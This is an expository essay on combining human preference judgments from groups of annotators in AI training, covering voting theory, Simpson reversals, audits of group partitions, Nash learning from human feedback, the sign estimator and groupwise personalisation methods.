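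Unclear instructions can lead different groups to judge outputs in different roles. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not clearly told whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own opinions. Suppose one contractor tells its staff to apply company policy and another asks for their own opinions. The two groups' answers may differ even if every annotator has the same values, and no way of combining the answers will fix this, because the groups have answered different questions.

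Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of judgment. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral. The correct dose of a medication is a question of fact, and whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks. For political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 American election, he recommends authority. The same mismatch could therefore be an error on a dosage question but defensible on a political one.

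### Annotators as evidence about a fact

When annotators judge a fact, we can ask whether a direct majority or a majority of group majorities is right more often. Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Philip Boland showed in 1989 that under these conditions a direct majority is also the more reliable of the two methods. Böttcher and Kernell extend his result to any number of layers of groups.

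Take nine annotators, each right with probability 0.6. The chance that at least five are right is 0.733. In a group of three, the chance that at least two are right is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648,

and the chance that at least two of three such groups are right is 3 × 0.648² × 0.352 + 0.648³ = 0.716. Seven annotators voting directly would be right with probability 0.710, so grouping costs almost as much accuracy as dismissing two of the nine.

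When voters are equally reliable and independent, only the number of votes on each side matters. Each extra vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Knowing which group a vote came from adds no information, so any method that sometimes chooses the answer with fewer votes must lose accuracy.

But the loss is small, and a developer can learn little from any one mismatch. With nine annotators in three groups of three, the routes can disagree only when the vote is 5–4, and they disagree about 9 per cent of the time. When they do, the direct majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single annotator. A developer who finds a mismatch on a factual question should lean towards the direct answer, but would do better to ask more people or look up the fact.

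Boland's result can fail when annotators share a source of error. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, studied this for animal groups that decide collectively, such as schools of fish. One of their examples, adapted to annotation, has 51 people checking a claim. Each person has a 60 per cent chance of relying on their own research, which is right 65 per cent of the time. Otherwise they rely on a web page they have all seen, which is right half the time.

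If the page is wrong, only 39 per cent of annotators answer correctly on average, so a majority vote among many annotators nearly always repeats the page's mistake. A direct vote of all 51 is right about 53 per cent of the time. Kao and Couzin found that the best structure for this case was one large group and six individuals, with one vote for each of the seven. Accuracy then rises to about 58 per cent, because the large group has only one vote however many of its members copied the page.

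This is a weak argument for grouping, because a randomly chosen annotator working alone would be right 59 per cent of the time and a panel of five would be right 62 per cent of the time. Smaller panels, or separate sources for each annotator, address the problem more directly. The best structure also depends on how often people use the shared source and how reliable it is, and developers rarely know either.

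Another exception arises when the best-informed groups supply the fewest judgments. Böttcher and Kernell consider three groups of five. In two of the groups, only three people in each vote, and each voter is right with probability 0.9. In the third, all five vote, and each is right with probability 0.1, as might happen if a mistranslated instruction misled the whole group. A majority of the groups is then right with probability 0.95, compared with 0.68 for a majority of all the individual votes.

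Grouping helps here because it limits the influence of the group that supplied the most bad votes. If the developer knows which annotators are reliable, it is better to weight their votes accordingly. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (Georgiou, 2015) describes weighted majority rules as the best solution for choices between two answers. The standard weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below one half, so a vote from the misled group would count against the answer it supports. With these weights, the eleven votes would give the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

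Annotators' judgments can also be evidence about what a community prefers. In that case, the goal is to estimate the share of people on each side, and Coyne argues that a yes-or-no label is the wrong kind of summary. In the first example of three groups, the majority labels would teach a reward model that A is the more popular response, even though it wasn't among the nine people who judged it. The mismatch is clearly an error here. However, if two countries have different standards of offensiveness, a share pooled across both may describe neither of them.

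### Equal individuals or groups with standing

If annotators hold authority, accuracy is no longer enough to choose between aggregation methods, because there may be no correct answer apart from the annotators' decision. The dispute is then over whether each person should have an equal vote, as in direct aggregation, or each group should, as in a majority of groups.

The losing side can argue that individuals should count equally. In the example of nine annotators, the five people who preferred B lost to four, but they could have won with the same opinions and numbers if they had been grouped differently. Group majorities also hide dissenting opinions. Kao and Couzin observe that in animal groups, only the majority opinion is passed on from each subgroup, so the minorities have no influence at the next level, even if together they make up most of the population.

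People in federations sometimes accept such results. In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported a proposal to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that the cantons joined the federation on the understanding that they would keep a say as cantons. A small canton might otherwise have had good reason not to join.

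Group standing can also protect permanent minorities, which was the political argument for weighting groups equally. Coyne notes that people often defend majority rule by saying that those who lose one vote may be in the majority on another, but a permanent minority has few such chances. Some decisions also affect one group far more than others. If a model translates a small religion's sacred texts, the religion's members seem to have a stronger claim to decide how it should do so than a random sample of the world's people.

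These arguments apply to few of the groups in AI training. A contractor's staff and the members of an opinion cluster never agreed to join a federation. Even a country's panel lacks the standing of a canton. Coyne argues that annotators can gain authority if they are a random or representative sample and the company consents to be bound by their decisions. A sample of 300 Kenyans might meet the first condition as a sample of Kenyans, but nobody has appointed them to speak for Kenya.

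Counting individuals equally is therefore the better default, and a developer who departs from it should be able to state the group's claim. A religious community might have such a claim over the translation of its own texts, but not over how a model explains tax law. The Swiss rule suggests a less drastic form of group standing, in which the cantons have a veto but don't choose the winner, so the existing law stays when the two majorities disagree. A developer could likewise leave a model's behaviour unchanged unless both routes support the new response, although this favours whatever the developer chose first.

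### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Reinforcement seems obvious because it only requires a developer to respect what every group already accepts. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, questioned the same intuition about individuals in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin objected that people may have the same preference for different reasons, which he called spurious unanimity, and that their agreement is then much less compelling.

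In a standard example, two men both prefer fighting a duel to making peace because each thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. Their preferences agree even though their beliefs can't both be right. If they had the same beliefs about the odds, at least one would expect to lose and might prefer peace.

The same thing can happen with model responses. Suppose a user asks about a disputed election. Response A recommends a long official report without summarising it, and response B gives a neutral account of the dispute. Group 1 is 80 per cent sure that the report confirms the result, and group 2 is 80 per cent sure that it proves fraud. Each group would value A at 10 if the report supports its side and at 0 if it doesn't, and values B at 6 either way. Both groups therefore value A at 0.8 × 10 = 8 and prefer it to B.

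But the report can support only one side, so A will be worth 10 to one group and 0 to the other, a total of 10, while B will be worth 6 to each, a total of 12. Both groups prefer A, the response with the lower total, only because at least one of them is mistaken. A method that preserves their agreement would therefore rank A above B because of that mistake.

Ordinary comparisons can't reveal why annotators agree, since an annotator who prefers A records the same label whatever the reason. Surveys that collect reasons as well as rankings, as OpenAI's CoVal project did, make it possible to check. Even when the reasons differ, a developer should be slow to overrule a unanimous preference, because different reasons are often compatible. If one group likes a response because it is short and another because it is accurate, both can be right, and their agreement is as good as any other. A company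 that may set aside agreement whenever it thinks people are misinformed could also set aside any result it dislikes. The objection to relying on agreement reached for different reasons is strongest when those reasons depend on conflicting factual claims that someone can check. The natural response is then to give the annotators the facts and ask them again.

### When the groups mislead

In a Simpson reversal, every group favours one response but the pooled data favour the other. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014) that neither level of data is always the right one, even though the group data are more detailed. The choice depends on what caused what, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

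Suppose 100 people judge response A and another 100 judge response B, and an analyst divides them into two groups.

| | Approve of A | Approve of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Group 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Everyone | 64 of 100 (64%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |

In one version of the example, the groups are two contractors. The first has lenient annotators and happened to receive most of the copies of A, which is why A leads in the bottom row. If each contractor had judged half the copies of each response, we would expect 55 per cent approval for B and 47.5 per cent for A. The results within each group therefore correctly show that B is the better response.

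In the other version, the developer assigned the responses at random, and group 1 consists of the people who understood what they read. Of those who saw A, 80 per cent understood it, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw B. A is clearer, and people who understand a response are more likely to approve of it. Comparing only people who understood, and then only people who didn't, ignores A's main advantage. The pooled data correctly show that A is the better response.

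The contractor affects which response a person sees and how strictly that person judges it, so the developer should compare responses within each contractor. A person's understanding depends partly on the response, so the developer should not hold it fixed. Countries and languages are usually like contractors, because annotators belong to them before they see any response. Opinion clusters need more care, because the votes the developer wants to combine also determine who is in each cluster.

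Even groups fixed in advance may be too coarse. If each contractor gives its strictest staff the hardest prompts, further dividing the annotators by strictness could reverse the result again. Reinforcement is therefore a good default for groups that existed before the feedback and that agree for compatible reasons. Every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes requires a reversal, so a developer committed to majority rule over everyone may still accept one, but should recognise that it follows from that commitment.

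### Unrepresentative annotators and unstable answers

A mismatch concerns how a developer combines a fixed set of judgments. Two other faults can produce a bad ranking whichever method the developer uses, and neither is evidence that the developer combined the groups badly.

Even when the group results match the pooled result, the annotators may not represent the people who matter. If two contractors both hire only university graduates, their groups may agree with each other and with the pooled result, while most of the model's users disagree with all of them. The match doesn't show what people who weren't asked think. How serious this is depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that if they only extend the designers' judgment, the complaint is misplaced. If they are evidence about a community's views, the sample should be proportional. If they are evidence about harm, variety may matter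 more than proportion, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that others miss. If they hold authority, they must be representative to have it.

The other fault is instability. Some people give a different answer when they see the same question again, as repeated ratings in the PRISM dataset showed. Suppose all nine annotators in the original example vote again, and each has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides. The same mismatch then has only a 41 per cent chance of reappearing. The rest of the time, the two routes will nearly always agree, sometimes on A and sometimes on B.

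Before arguing about the standing of groups in that example, the developer needs to know whether the annotators have settled preferences about A and B at all. A mismatch that persists under repeated questioning and appears across many similar prompts deserves much more attention than one found in a single round of votes.

### Rankings, behaviour and values

A reward model that ranks B above A has learned something about the recorded choices. It takes several further steps to conclude from this that the trained language model holds particular values.

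First, the reward model and the policy can favour different responses. Suppose the starting model gives A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.04. At β = 50, training raises B to 45 per cent, so the language model still answers A more often even though the reward model ranks B first. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of the higher-reward response by the larger factor, but which response users see more often also depends on the starting model. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that a reward model with desirable properties need not produce a policy that has them.

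Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If an honest medical answer scores 8 and an honest review of a poem scores 3, that is not evidence that the model gives honesty more weight in medicine.

When people say that someone values honesty, they usually mean that the person tells the truth in many situations, including some where a lie would be easier. We can apply the same test to a language model without deciding whether it has beliefs or feelings, but we have to observe the trained model on new prompts. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned preference has to extend from the responses people judged to new responses, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. A reversal between two jokes shows almost nothing about the model's values. If reversals occurred on hundreds of prompts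 where honesty conflicts with kindness, we would have reason to expect different behaviour in such conflicts, but we would still have to test for it.

A learned pattern also doesn't have to match the values of any annotator. If half the annotators think a model should always answer a certain question and half think it should always refuse, ordinary training may produce a model that answers about half the time, which no annotator asked for. Some of the pattern may not come from the annotators at all. Coyne observes that in Constitutional AI, the model that applies a principle such as "avoid harm" gets its understanding of those words from its original training data. Two companies could give the same public constitution to different models and get different judgments.

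These distinctions affect who is responsible for a model's behaviour. Coyne warns that a company may describe its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping much of the control itself, which he compares to laundering responsibility. This can easily happen when the company chooses the groups. If 56 of 81 people opposed the response a model now gives, and that response won because the company sorted them into nine panels, the company made the decision, even though members of the public cast every vote.

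## Can feedback be collected in groups without distorting the result?

A developer can prevent many mismatches by changing what the groups report and which responses they judge. Other remedies change what the model learns from comparisons, or give different users different answers. Each remedy fixes only some of the failures.

### Reporting counts instead of verdicts

The simplest change is for each group to report how many of its members preferred each response in every pair, which shows the size of each majority. In the earlier Borda count example, ten annotators in two groups ranked three responses, and C narrowly lost in both groups but won easily overall. The table below gives the margins from those ballots, meaning the number of people who prefer the first response in each pair minus the number who prefer the second.

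| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +5 | +1 | −5 |
| Group 2 | −5 | −5 | +1 |
| Sum of the two groups | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Direct count of all ten | 0 (5–5) | −4 (3–7) | −4 (3–7) |

The sum matches the direct count, and C beats both rivals by 7 to 3. From these totals the developer can apply any rule that uses only pairwise votes, including Borda's method and the Kemeny rule. Instant-runoff voting also requires the number of people who submitted each ranking. Ten responses form 45 pairs but can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so for that rule it is easier to send the ballots than a count for every possible ranking.

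Groups should report the number of votes for each option, not just the margin. A margin of +2 could come from a 6–4 vote or a 51–49 vote, and a Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of 0.41 to the first and 0.04 to the second. When only one person judges each pair, as in much training data, the table of counts is the same as the list of comparisons, so reporting counts doesn't reduce the amount of data.

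Counts can also reveal how individuals voted. If a panel of three reports a 3–0 result, anyone who knows its members knows all their votes. Secure summation reduces this risk by letting the developer learn the total without seeing any group's figure. Take the nine annotators whose three groups had margins of +1, +1 and −3. Each pair of groups privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its margin and the other subtracts. Suppose groups 1 and 2 pick 40, groups 1 and 3 pick 17, and groups 2 and 3 pick 25. Group 1 then sends 1 + 40 + 17 = 58, group 2 sends 1 − 40 + 25 = −14, and group 3 sends −3 − 17 − 25 = −45. The random numbers cancel, and the three messages add up to −1, the correct total. (Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a message gives away nothing about the margin.)

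If a group drops out halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the total is useless unless the system can recover them. The developer also can't see whether the groups disagreed or whether one invented its figures. Someone who wants both privacy and an audit therefore needs a trusted third party to hold the individual records.

### Giving groups the same comparisons

Adding up counts doesn't prevent a Simpson reversal like the earlier one, in which two groups both favoured A but had judged different pairs. The cheapest protection is to assign comparisons to groups at random, so that each group supplies about the same share of every kind of comparison and the developer pays for no extra labels. This is harder when the groups read different languages, because the developer has to translate some prompts. In online RLHF, the developer can mix pairs from earlier rounds into later ones.

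Having every group judge the same pairs takes more comparisons, but it also shows which prompts the groups disagree on. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, judging every pair once takes 6,000 comparisons. If three people in each of five groups judge every pair, it takes 90,000. A developer could do this for a small sample and assign the remaining comparisons at random.

The developer can also reweight existing data. In the example, each group made ten comparisons of one pair and 100 of the other. If both groups have equal total weight on each pair, A ranks first again, with a win rate of 60 per cent against C, compared with 50 per cent for B.

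Reweighting makes the result less precise, because ten comparisons now determine half of each figure. A's lead of 10 percentage points has a standard error (a measure of its typical random error) of about 8.5 points. It would have been about 5.3 points if each group had divided its 110 comparisons evenly between the two pairs. Reweighting also can't supply comparisons that a group never made.

A common set of pairs isn't always enough, as the earlier chain of comparisons through C and D showed. Comparing every pair of responses equally often prevents such reversals if the reward model can score responses freely. Otherwise, the developer also has to consider the responses' features, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's result about evenly spread comparisons.

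### Publishing the rule and auditing the groups

A developer who chooses the groups after seeing the judgments can choose the winner. Publishing the rule, the weights and the division into groups in advance prevents this. Keeping the vote separate from training also helps, as Freedman (2026) proposes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Her system fits a small reward model to each annotator and selects some of these models as a jury. The jury ranks several candidate responses, and a published voting rule picks one. Anyone with the rankings can rerun the vote under another rule. In tests with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the choice of jury and the choice of rule could change the outcome substantially. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because near-copies of a response don't affect its result, but this rule can reject a response that every group chose.

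An audit of a scheme that uses groups could proceed as follows.

1. Before collecting feedback, publish the rule, the weight of each group and the partition. If a clustering method will form the groups, publish its settings. List the alternative partitions that the audit will use, so that nobody can pick convenient ones later.
2. Store each judgment with the pair of responses, a pseudonym for the annotator, and the annotator's contractor, country and language.
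3. For each prompt, compute both the direct result and the result under the published partition.
4. Repeat the group calculation for the listed alternatives and for many random partitions with the same group sizes.
5. Count the prompts on which the winner changes. Count separately those on which every group chose one response and the direct result was another.
6. Put a sample of these prompts to the same annotators again, to check that their answers are stable, and publish all the results.

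The nine annotators, four of whom prefer A, can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways. A wins two of the three groups in 60 of these splits, or 21 per cent. The auditor would report that B wins the direct count and most of the possible group counts, and that A's victory depended on an unusual split. If grouping by country produced mismatches much more often than random groups of the same sizes, the developer would know that opinions differ systematically between countries, but whether countries should count as groups would still be a political question.

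A fixed plan is also harder to correct. If the developer learns that a contractor misunderstood the instructions, it has good reason to change the weights, and should then publish the results with both the old and the new weights. Announcing an unfair partition early also does not make it fair.

### Groups that comparisons cannot reveal

An audit can test only the groups that someone recorded. Suppose a developer receives one anonymous comparison from each of many people, and the votes split evenly between A and B. Everyone may be unsure and choosing at random, half the people may always prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects.

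Asking the same people twice separates the first two cases. A person who tosses a coin changes their answer half the time, whereas a person with a fixed preference never does. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people disagree, and D_same the chance that one person gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by

τ = 2 × (D_diff − D_same).

τ is 0 if everyone answers by tossing a coin and 1 if there are two equal camps with fixed views. If different people disagree half the time and individuals contradict themselves 20 per cent of the time, τ is 0.6. A "no preference" button reveals the third case. These changes require extra labels and a new form, and the formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time. People who remember their first answer will look more decided than they are. The paper's tests use only synthetic data.

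With three responses, single comparisons can also fail to show which one is a compromise. Suppose half of a population ranks A > B > C and the other half ranks C > B > A. In another population, half rank B > A > C and half rank C > A > B. Every pairwise vote is tied in both populations, but everyone's middle choice is B in the first and A in the second. Rankings would show the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise preferences can't identify types of annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and co-authors, which recommends richer feedback for the same reason. A ranking links several choices made by one person. A developer who removes annotators' pseudonyms to protect their privacy loses such links and the chance to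 find groups that nobody defined in advance.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Since it doesn't have to score each response, it can represent majority cycles.

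Training is then a game between two policies. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and each tries to produce the one that people would prefer. Raheja and Pochhi define the goal as a policy that does at least as well against every rival as the rival does against it. In other words, for every policy π,

P(π* beats π) ≥ 1/2.

During training, the policy competes against versions of itself and moves towards responses that win. If the developer places no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery.

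The developer combines groups by adding their margins, weighted by group size, and then solving the game. A policy that is unbeaten in every group is also unbeaten overall, as with maximal lotteries. This still holds when every policy must stay within a fixed distance of the starting model, if all the groups use the same starting model and limit.

Averaging the groups' finished policies can give a very different result from adding their margins first. In the table of margins, A beats both rivals in group 1, so that group's solution always gives A, while group 2's always gives B. The average policy therefore gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. If the developer adds the margins first, the solution always gives C, which seven of the ten annotators prefer to A and seven prefer to B.

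Nash learning also removes one weakness of reward models. In the ideal case, the preference model learns each pair's win rate separately, so the result doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. It does depend on who judged each pair, so the groups still need to judge comparable sets of pairs. The method also ignores how strongly people feel. With two responses, it chooses the one most people prefer, even if they barely care and the rest care a great deal.

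### Recovering average utility

If a developer knew each response's utility (its benefit to each person, measured on a common scale), they could merge the groups' averages exactly by weighting each group by its size. But comparisons between responses don't measure utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that developers can't, in general, learn average utility from anonymous comparisons, and that DPO, like ordinary reward modelling, follows the Borda count instead.

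In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in which 70 per cent of users gain 1 from a response, compared with a standard alternative, and 30 per cent lose 10, for an average loss of 2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those who gain choose the response 73 per cent of the time and those who lose almost never do. The response therefore wins 51 per cent of comparisons, and ordinary training scores it above the alternative. For a linear reward model with normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives less weight to people whose choices are more consistent, and so gives the least weight to those with the strongest preferences.

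The sign estimator changes the loss function. Ordinary training fits scores to the share of people who prefer each response. The sign estimator instead finds scores that put the chosen response ahead, by any margin, in as many comparisons as possible, so in effect it fits the majority's choice on each pair.

A majority vote ranks responses by average utility if individual differences are symmetric, meaning that each departure from the average is as common as its opposite. When two responses have the same average utility, the departures in each direction cancel and the vote is tied. Raising one response's average utility raises its share of the votes, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average.

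In a test with 200 simulated people based on real survey answers, GPT-4o-mini supplied each person's preferences between chatbot responses. Compared with ordinary training, the sign estimator reduced the error in the direction of the learned weights from 63 degrees to 41, and the rate of disagreement with the true average preference from about 12 per cent to 8. It also did better than a method that sorted the simulated people into two, three or five clusters and fitted a reward model to each. However, the sign estimator can need a lot of data, because the proven bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving that bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

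The symmetry condition is a serious restriction when groups differ in size. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator would also choose the harmful response, because 51 per cent of comparisons favour it. Groups also can't merge their separate estimates, because each estimate shows the direction of a group's average weights but not their length. Suppose one group on average gives accuracy a weight of 10 and brevity a weight of 0, while an equally large group gives them 0 and 1. In the true average, accuracy has ten times the weight of brevity, but averaging the two directions would weight them equally. The developer has to apply the method to the pooled comparisons instead. That works here because two equal groups lie symmetrically on either side of their average.

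Another approach uses the time people take to choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that people decide by a drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and fluctuates at random while drifting towards the response they prefer at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility between the two responses. The person chooses when the leaning reaches a threshold, b for one response or −b for the other. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce fast choices. If we ignore the times, the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model.

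Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t. If z is +1 when a person chooses A and −1 when they choose B, the product z · w(t) has an average of exactly v. One choice from each anonymous person is therefore enough to estimate the average utility difference:

(z₁w(t₁) + … + zₙw(tₙ)) / n.

This is an ordinary mean, so averaging the group results, weighted by group size, gives exactly the pooled result if every group uses the same threshold b. The developer can estimate b from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

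In simulations, the error of a Bradley-Terry model stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of the new estimate continued to fall. In a real dataset, 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Both methods came very close to the average preference, with a similarity of about 0.998 using response times and 0.994 without them, where 1 is a perfect match. Nobody in this study compared chatbot responses, where a slow answer may only mean that the text took longer to read.

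The assumption of a shared threshold is also doubtful for groups in AI training. If one contractor pays per comparison and another pays by the hour, the first contractor's staff will probably decide faster. The formula would then treat their speed as a sign of strong preference and give their choices too much weight.

### Different answers for different groups

The remedies described so far still produce one policy for everyone. Much of the conflict disappears if the model can answer each group differently. Five of the nine annotators get the response they prefer if everyone receives B, compared with seven if groups 1 and 2 receive A and group 3 receives B.

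When each user belongs to exactly one group, the developer can train a separate policy for each group. But users belong to many groups at once, and each user can receive only one policy. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method that learns one policy for all the combinations together.

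The measure of success is distortion, which is the average utility a group would get from its best fixed policy divided by the average utility it actually gets. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed policy would give the group 28 per cent more utility. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang showed earlier that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion for a whole population when everyone receives the same policy, but their result doesn't cover how well each group does.

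GLHF works on one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. It keeps a policy and a weight for every group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random, and the user chooses between them. GLHF then shifts the policy of each of the user's groups towards the winner and away from the loser, and it raises the weight of any group whose own policy would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of the mixtures from every round.

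Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough users, no fixed policy beats the result by more than a small margin in any of the groups. Halving that margin for a group takes about four times as many of its members. Adding more groups costs little, but a very small group requires a large total sample. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the limit on each group's distortion approaches

(c/2) · (eᶜ + 1)/(eᶜ − 1),

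where utilities run from 0 to 1 and c measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. The limit is 1.08 for c = 1, 2.07 for c = 4 and about 5 for c = 10. It rises because people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less in the worst case. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, though, the group's distortion approaches 1, provided the policy may move far enough from its starting point to give that response every time.

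The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training, then used other people's ratings to measure utility.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
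|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Choosing a coffee at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average utility but moved towards coffees that several of the groups disliked. GLHF with six groups did not sacrifice the population as a whole, whose distortion was 0.99, compared with 1.01 for Nash learning. (A figure below 1 is possible because GLHF can give different people different coffees, while the benchmark can't.)

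This test is small. The people in it always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theoretical limit is infinite in that setting, although GLHF kept its advantage when the researchers added noise. The researchers chose several of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses groups, and they didn't compare GLHF with other such methods. A second experiment used six answers to why the sky is blue, but a language model playing different characters supplied all the ratings.

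When groups overlap, the population can also be served worse than every group in it. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who all value response A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, the other contains types 2 and 3, and the policy gives A only to type 2. Each group gets half the utility it could have, so its distortion is 2. But the population gets only a third, a distortion of 3, because type 2 counts towards both groups. This can't happen if each user belongs to exactly one group, since the population's utility is then the average of the groups' utilities, weighted by size. When groups overlap, the developer can add a group containing everyone, as in the coffee experiment.

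Tailoring answers to groups requires the system to know which groups each user belongs to. Some people won't want to reveal their religion or politics, and a system that guesses will sometimes be wrong. Even a correctly labelled user may not share the group's preferences, as with the two annotators who were outvoted in groups 1 and 2. On factual questions, two groups may prefer contradictory accounts of the same election, and giving each group the account it prefers would leave at least one of them misinformed.

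Personalised answers also can't settle questions about harm to third parties. Suppose most members of one group think a model should help users find a stranger's home address, and most members of another think it should refuse. If the model follows each user's group, members of the first group can use it to find the addresses of people in the second, most of whom opposed this. Distortion doesn't measure this harm, because it counts only the benefit to the user who receives the response. The model needs a single rule about addresses, so the developer still has to combine the judgments of both groups.
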